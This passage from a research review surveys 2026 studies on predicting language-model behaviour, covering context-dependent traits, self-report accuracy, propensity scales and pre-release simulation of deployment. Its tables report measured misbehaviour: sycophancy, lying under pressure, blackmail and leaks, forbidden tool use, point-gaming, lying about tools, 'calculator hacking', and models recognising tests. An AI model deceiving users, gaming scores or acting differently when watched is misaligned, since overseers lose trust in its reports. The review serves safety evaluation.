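Here τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. They then let the response vary by person, since a party may make one guest louder and another quieter. Situations matter a great deal for people. Harry and Feng cite a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in 26 traits was within individuals rather than between them, although that share includes measurement noise.

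The same split works for language models. In the invented example below, two models flatter users at different rates in essays and in chats.

| Invented flattery rates | Model A, essays | Model A, chats | Model B, essays | Model B, chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Case 2 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

In both cases, the setting accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. In case 1, the other 20 per cent comes from the difference between the models, because B flatters 10 points more than A in each setting. In case 2, it comes from the combination of model and setting. Both models average 25 per cent, but B flatters more than A in essays and less in chats. A developer who tested the models only on essays would conclude that B flatters more, which would be true of chats only in case 1.

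### How model rankings change with the context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured these shares in an exploratory experiment. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video-blog script and a neutral version. Classifiers scored each text for six emotions and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers subtracted the score of a fixed reference text on the same topic, then ranked the models on each trait in each context.

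Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. With n models and m contexts, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks over the contexts and R̄ the average of these sums. Without ties,

W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every context gives the same ranking, and would average about 0.2 for five unrelated rankings. For the 11 traits, W ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise, with a mean of 0.66. The average correlation between two contexts' rankings therefore ranged from 0.20 to 0.88.

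On average, the model accounted for 40 per cent of the variance, the context for 40 per cent and the combination of the two for 20 per cent. The shares varied widely between traits.

| Trait | W | Model | Context | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | 0.90 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 65% | 5% | 29% |
| Anger | 0.69 | 46% | 14% | 41% |
| Sadness | 0.50 | 14% | 67% | 18% |
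| Fear | 0.36 | 9% | 72% | 20% |

A context that makes all the models equally more fearful leaves their order unchanged, so a large context share does not by itself change a ranking. The ranking for fear is unstable because the models differ so little in their overall level of fear that even a moderate combination share outweighs those differences. The video-blog script changed the rankings most, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.36 with those from the other contexts.

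These percentages are shares of small differences. Half of the average scores were within 0.3 percentage points of the reference text's score, and the largest difference was 8 points. The calculation has no separate term for noise, so sampling error probably inflates the combination's share.

### Stated values in different writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues' main experiments on values involved larger effects. Five models made pairwise choices, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. The prompt presented the choice either as a bare question or as part of a writing task. Earlier researchers had used such choices to argue that models have stable preferences, and had shown that these preferences survive rewording.

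Trhlik and colleagues also found that rewording matters little but the writing task matters more. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 per cent). Rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10 per cent), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5 per cent), about the rate expected by chance.

Some of these changes were common to all five models. Relative to its own average, each model favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video-blog script and countries of the Global North more when answering the bare question. A developer could anticipate such shared changes by testing other models. The bare question is therefore one context among several, and its results may not be near the middle of their range.

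The researchers then had the models choose among 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to a nuclear war, and fitted a score to each outcome. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. A broad description such as "prefers saving a life to receiving money" is therefore a fairly safe basis for prediction.

A precise exchange rate between two outcomes is a much less reliable predictor. Trhlik and colleagues computed the ratio of the two scores for each pair of outcomes in five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of that gap must be noise, since five estimates would differ even if the true ratio stayed the same. Reasoning before the choice also seems to widen the gap. In Qwen3-30B, the figure was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without.

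This matters in close decisions. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the self-modification of an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog script and for none in the other three contexts. Testing only the bare question would not have revealed these rankings.

Personality questionnaires show a similar pattern. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (software that runs a model as an agent). Under neutral conditions, repeated tests gave nearly the same scores. They then told the systems to imagine a situation, such as being in a bar or having lost a job. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. When the same model ran in the AutoGen framework, the score fell by nearly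 20 points in several of the imagined locations. A repeatable score can therefore still depend on the surrounding software. But the experiment measured only questionnaire answers, and a model told to imagine losing its job may just be role-playing as instructed.

### Testing self-knowledge as prediction

Developers could avoid some of this testing if a model could report how it would behave in each situation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can do this, using nine evaluations and nine models. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning, making twelve configurations.

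Each evaluation has many conditions, and the researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. A predictor estimates these rates, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates across conditions.

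Before testing any self-reports, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. Let r_pool be the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the noise ceiling for that model. Then

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, the other models explain (0.60/0.90)², or 44 per cent, of the predictable variation. The remaining 56 per cent is the model-specific share. Dividing by the ceiling keeps noise out of that share.

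Because a correlation ignores the overall level, a model that gave in to users exactly 20 points more often than average in every subject would have a model-specific share of zero, apart from noise. The formula therefore measures the combination of model and situation, not the model's stable level.

The share ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent. Blandfort and Pawar use these figures only to rank the evaluations, because the figures depend on which models are in the pool and how well the ceilings are estimated. The figures are also upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable quirks it cannot report.

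### Self-reports against other predictors

In the simplest self-report, the model reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many cases out of 100 it would take the action. In a version that gives it more information, the model sees the exact test questions and predicts its behaviour on each. Blandfort and Pawar also showed models the exact questions but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. The last column of the table shows how well the other models' average behaviour predicts each model's behaviour, with no self-report.

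| Evaluation | Self-report | Self-prediction, exact items | AI agents in general, exact items | Average of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
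| Breaking airline policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing the airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Mean over all models and evaluations | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description of a situation are almost useless, partly because models often give the same answer for every condition. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject. Presenting each choice as a conflict between two values and asking which the model would put first didn't help much, and the answers scored 0.09.

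Showing the model the exact items improves its predictions, apparently because the items are informative and not because the model has self-knowledge. The difference between 0.24 for the model's own behaviour and 0.28 for AI agents in general could be due to chance. Each model's predictions about itself also correlated nearly as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

Models also showed no special insight into their own behaviour when given their records. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. The models scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, predicting from the same records, scored 0.28.

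On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models consistently predicted lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they worked from a description and 9 points when they had the exact items. A developer who has to rely on such a question would do better to ask about AI agents in general, because the answers predict behaviour about as well and are less biased in the model's favour.

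The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After the researchers controlled for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions from the exact items still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, mostly in the demographic-bias and sycophancy evaluations. They note that this could also arise if a model reads the items differently from the other models.

Larger models did not clearly give better self-reports. The three frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of the behaviours in that record, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe how it behaved before fine-tuning.

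### Where the average of other models fails

The average of other models is the best overall predictor in the table, much as fine-tuning results from other models were the best guide to spillover between traits. Blandfort and Pawar do not require self-prediction to beat this average, because it uses behaviour measured in the same conditions it predicts. The average does help in interpreting a good score. If a self-report scores 0.5 on an evaluation where the average of other models scores 0.9, the self-report may contain no information specific to that model.

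The average predicts poorly where models respond differently to the same situations. In the airline evaluation, a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and the software doesn't stop the agent from granting it. The average scored −0.09 at predicting which tasks would lead a model to break the policy. That figure is imprecise, because there were only seven test tasks and the average scored 0.32 on the development tasks. The average was also a weak predictor of demographic bias (0.31) and of blackmail and similar acts (0.30).

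A predictor can also overstate or understate how often a model acts harmfully, which the correlations don't show. In the blackmail evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the 24 conditions, with 20 attempts at each. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave both models out of the correlations, because a predictor can't rank conditions that all have a rate of zero. Several other models did act harmfully, so their average would have overstated the danger from these two. It would also understate the danger from an unusually harmful model, which is the one a developer most needs to identify. The two models may still act harmfully in real use, since the researchers could not check whether the models had recognised a test.

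Using the average also requires running the other models in the new situation. Anyone who can do that can usually run the model of interest too, which is more informative. The average is most useful when the model of interest is unfinished or when outsiders cannot access it.

### When self-reports do track behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) argues that self-reports look like worse predictors than they are because researchers ask the wrong questions. In a typical Big Five item, the model says whether it agrees with a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Even in people, such broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. Researchers using the theory of planned behaviour, another approach from psychology, ask about attitudes and intentions towards one named action in one setting, such as turning over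 cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The researchers gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models and measured their behaviour on four tasks. The models took risks in a card game, faced pressure to agree with a wrong majority, stated their confidence in answers before and after a chance to revise it (the honesty task), and sorted words in a test of implicit bias. Each model did this about 54 times with different temperatures, random seeds, system prompts and versions of the questionnaire. The correlations show whether a model behaved differently in runs where it had described itself differently.

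Big Five answers had almost no predictive value, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The table also shows the results for separate conversations and the correlation between behaviour in the two kinds of session.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Consistency of behaviour between sessions |
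| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the sycophancy task, the questionnaire apparently influenced the model's behaviour. A model that had just endorsed holding its ground could read that answer in the conversation and act on it. When the questionnaire was removed from the conversation, the self-reports no longer predicted behaviour, although they remained fairly consistent (0.59). A developer who asks a model about sycophancy and tests it in the same conversation would therefore overestimate how well the answer predicts behaviour elsewhere.

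Self-reports remained correlated with behaviour on the implicit-bias task, where the behaviour hardly depended on the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shapes both the self-reports and the behaviour. But the correlation was negative, as the researchers expected from similar findings in people. When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it gave more stereotyped responses. A developer who knew this could use the self-report as a warning, but anyone who took it at face value would make the wrong prediction. On the honesty task the correlation was positive and mostly persisted, but the researchers call this result provisional because they could not fully rule out an effect of each model's general style of answering.

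Averages over models also hide large differences. Of the 11 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions. In Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models one of 30 character descriptions made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine. A model's self-description can thus change without a matching change in its behaviour, as also happened with the fine-tuned models that gave harmful advice and described themselves as aligned.

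Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and Blandfort and Pawar found an average correlation of only 0.01 for its self-reports. The two studies' results are compatible because their correlations measure different things. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the model's settings on the same task, so a high correlation means that self-reports change along with behaviour on that task, whereas Blandfort and Pawar kept the model the same and varied the situation. A model's self-reports could correctly indicate that one system prompt makes it more honest than another, yet fail to predict in which situations it will lie. Predicting behaviour in untested situations requires self-reports that distinguish between situations, and so far the evidence that they can is very weak.

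### Measuring a propensity on a scale

A developer can also estimate a trait from behaviour, without asking the model about itself. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this by placing models and tasks on a common scale. More of a capability is always better, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but an overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500.

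Each task therefore has an "ideal band" from b_l to b_u, and a model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

where σ again converts any number into a probability. The first factor is low if the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is low if it has too much. The constant a sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and A makes P equal to 1 in the middle. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the money example a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With their standard adjustment for narrow bands and a starting value of 1 for a, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds 17 per cent of the time.

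GPT-4.1 assigned each task a band using written descriptions of seven levels, from −3 to +3. The researchers then found the θ that best fit each model's successes and failures on about 250 easy questions per propensity. They tested twelve models on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge.

Scores on the scale change as expected when a system prompt tells a model to be, for example, more or less risk-averse. For most combinations of model and propensity, the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or more. Models also differed without any such prompt. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is close to reckless, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. Because a system prompt can change a score so easily, the score applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who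 changes the prompt would have to measure it again.

To find out whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers trained a classifier for each model to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. One version used only each question's capability requirements, on 18 scales. The other also used the question's bands for three propensities. The questions came from six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, none designed to measure a propensity.

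When the classifier had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the extra information raised AUROC by 0.0015, which could be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. The information helped more in a new setting than in a familiar one, as one would want from a stable driver of behaviour. But the gain is small, and the experiment doesn't show whether any three additional descriptions of the questions would have helped as much.

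The classifier also never received the model's measured θ. It learned how each model reacts to different bands from that model's results on the other benchmarks. The gain is therefore evidence that describing tasks by the propensities they call for helps, but not direct evidence that a risk-aversion score from one set of questions predicts how much risk the model will take elsewhere.

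## Forecasting misbehaviour rates by simulating deployment

A developer can also forecast a model's behaviour by testing it in situations so close to real use that the results need little generalising. This doesn't require identifying a trait, motive or internal feature. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, measured how often its replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these rates with those after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21.

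### Building the simulation

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. For each message, they delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then settle on a grading prompt for each kind, which another language model uses to flag replies. The share of replies flagged is the forecast. After release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model.

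Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or presenting a guess as certain. For these nine, the grader also reads the model's reasoning.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's programming agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

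### Forecasts against measured rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first, Challenging Prompts, is an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. These prompts produce far more misbehaviour than ordinary use does, so the researchers used results from three earlier models to convert test scores into expected rates. They could do this for nine categories of disallowed content. The second alternative assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

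The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Category | Measured after release | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | none | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
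| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | none | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its prompts drew no unsafe replies from any model and so could not show a change. Of the 10 changes outside extremism, the simulation got 9 right and Challenging Prompts got 7.

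The simulation predicted the rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Overall, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66), although it was better in 11 of the 20 categories. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, both methods were off by a median factor of about 1.5. The simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in the first group. It is also impossible to know before release which categories will be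 in that group.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across releases. The worst errors were about ten times larger. Forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the categories differ so much in frequency that even out-of-date rates would probably correlate strongly with the measured ones.

### Where the errors came from

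To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the prefixes came from the right period and model, any gap between the simulated and measured rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies on these prefixes with its replies on those from GPT-5.2's conversations, to see how much the change in conversations mattered.

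Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during that time. Very recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods the study used.

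Comparing the forecast with real use cannot reveal every error, because the same grader scores the replies before and after release. If the grader misses a kind of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's reasoning showing its intent, which the reasoning of future models may not do.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

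When asked to classify complete conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated ones as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 and 5.4 per cent). It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of every group of ordinary evaluations as tests, including coding benchmarks, exam questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. It also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 0.84 to 76 per cent of ordinary evaluations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

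If the model is equally suspicious of being tested in both settings, evaluation awareness would not distort the forecast. However, this experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues another model's conversation and might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

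*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Rates measured on WildChat prompts correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote them. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to work with tools than in the others. WildChat contains little such work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

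An outsider usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Other developers already use WildChat as a stand-in for real traffic. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) reports that Beam refused 2.3 per cent of 100,000 WildChat prompts and redirected another 1.1 per cent. On harmless requests written to test sensitive subjects, Beam failed to comply 18.5 per cent of the time. Using the 18.5 per cent figure to forecast behaviour in ordinary chat would probably greatly overestimate refusals. Reflection does not compare the results from either set of prompts with real use.

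### How many conversations a rare behaviour requires

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so p = 0.0001. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

which is about 30,000 conversations. The same formula shows what zero cases would mean. After n conversations without a case, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

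| Conversations | Chance of at least one case if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the rate after zero cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

If a test finds zero cases in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million. This upper limit holds only if the grader catches every case. If it catches half, the limit doubles to 600 per million.

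Measuring a rate of misbehaviour takes far more data than finding one case. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 conversations on average, the expected count in 30,000 conversations is three, but anything from one to six would be unremarkable. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, a developer needs about 100 cases, or a million conversations.

An audit for unknown behaviours also needs several examples of a behaviour to find it. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit finds any new kind of misaligned behaviour that appears at least ten times. On that assumption, they could use 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 to rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The evidence for the assumption is thin. The audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that is one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

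OpenAI says its method can detect failures only if they occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, developers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a case. But a service with hundreds of millions of conversations a day would produce dozens of cases daily.

### Long tasks with tools

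An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents, and had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

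A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with all of them, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but report no rates from its actual use for comparison.

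The simulation also covers only the model's response to the latest user message. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns in preliminary chat experiments, but persistent users may matter more with agents. When Reflection placed Beam at a fixed point where the next step was harmful, Beam never took that step. When a simulated malicious user pressed it for up to 15 turns, Beam complied in 14.5 per cent of cases. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring, so the difference can't be attributed to persistence alone.

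### What knowledge of a driver could add

Knowledge of an internal direction has already helped with one kind of rare event. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They steer the model against its refusal direction to make harmful replies common, then correct for the steering:

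estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, p and q are the probabilities that the original and steered models give to reply xᵢ, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 steered replies are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the steered model to write each of them. The estimate is 200/(1,000 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000.

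On 313 harmful requests to five small models, estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, using a different steering direction for each. The direction need not match the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour in the model, because the correction removes the effect of steering on average. But if steering seldom produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original model would give, a finite sample can miss them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

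This helps when a reply is rare, but not when the prompt that leads to it is rare. A small change of wording can also make an estimate useless. Phi-4, one of the five models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Angell and colleagues did predict the worst risk among unseen prompts from a sample of others, but both groups contained rewordings of the same requests. They have not tried the method on real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest extending their simulation by oversampling risky cases and correcting for the oversampling.

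Knowing what drives a misbehaviour could also help forecast its rate when the users change. Suppose a model flatters users in 20 per cent of conversations about personal disputes and 2 per cent of others. If disputes rise from 5 to 25 per cent of conversations, the overall rate should rise from 2.9 to 6.5 per cent. This calculation requires only the right categories and a stable rate within each. A developer who knew what drives flattery would know which categories to use and whether to expect the same rates from new users.

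Misbehaviour rates are harder to forecast for new uses, because past traffic contains no rates to reweight. A stable driver of behaviour would be most valuable here and in long tasks with tools, where it could be used to forecast rates under conditions that no earlier conversation contains. None of the studies discussed so far has used a driver to forecast a misbehaviour rate for a new product or group of users and then checked the forecast after release.
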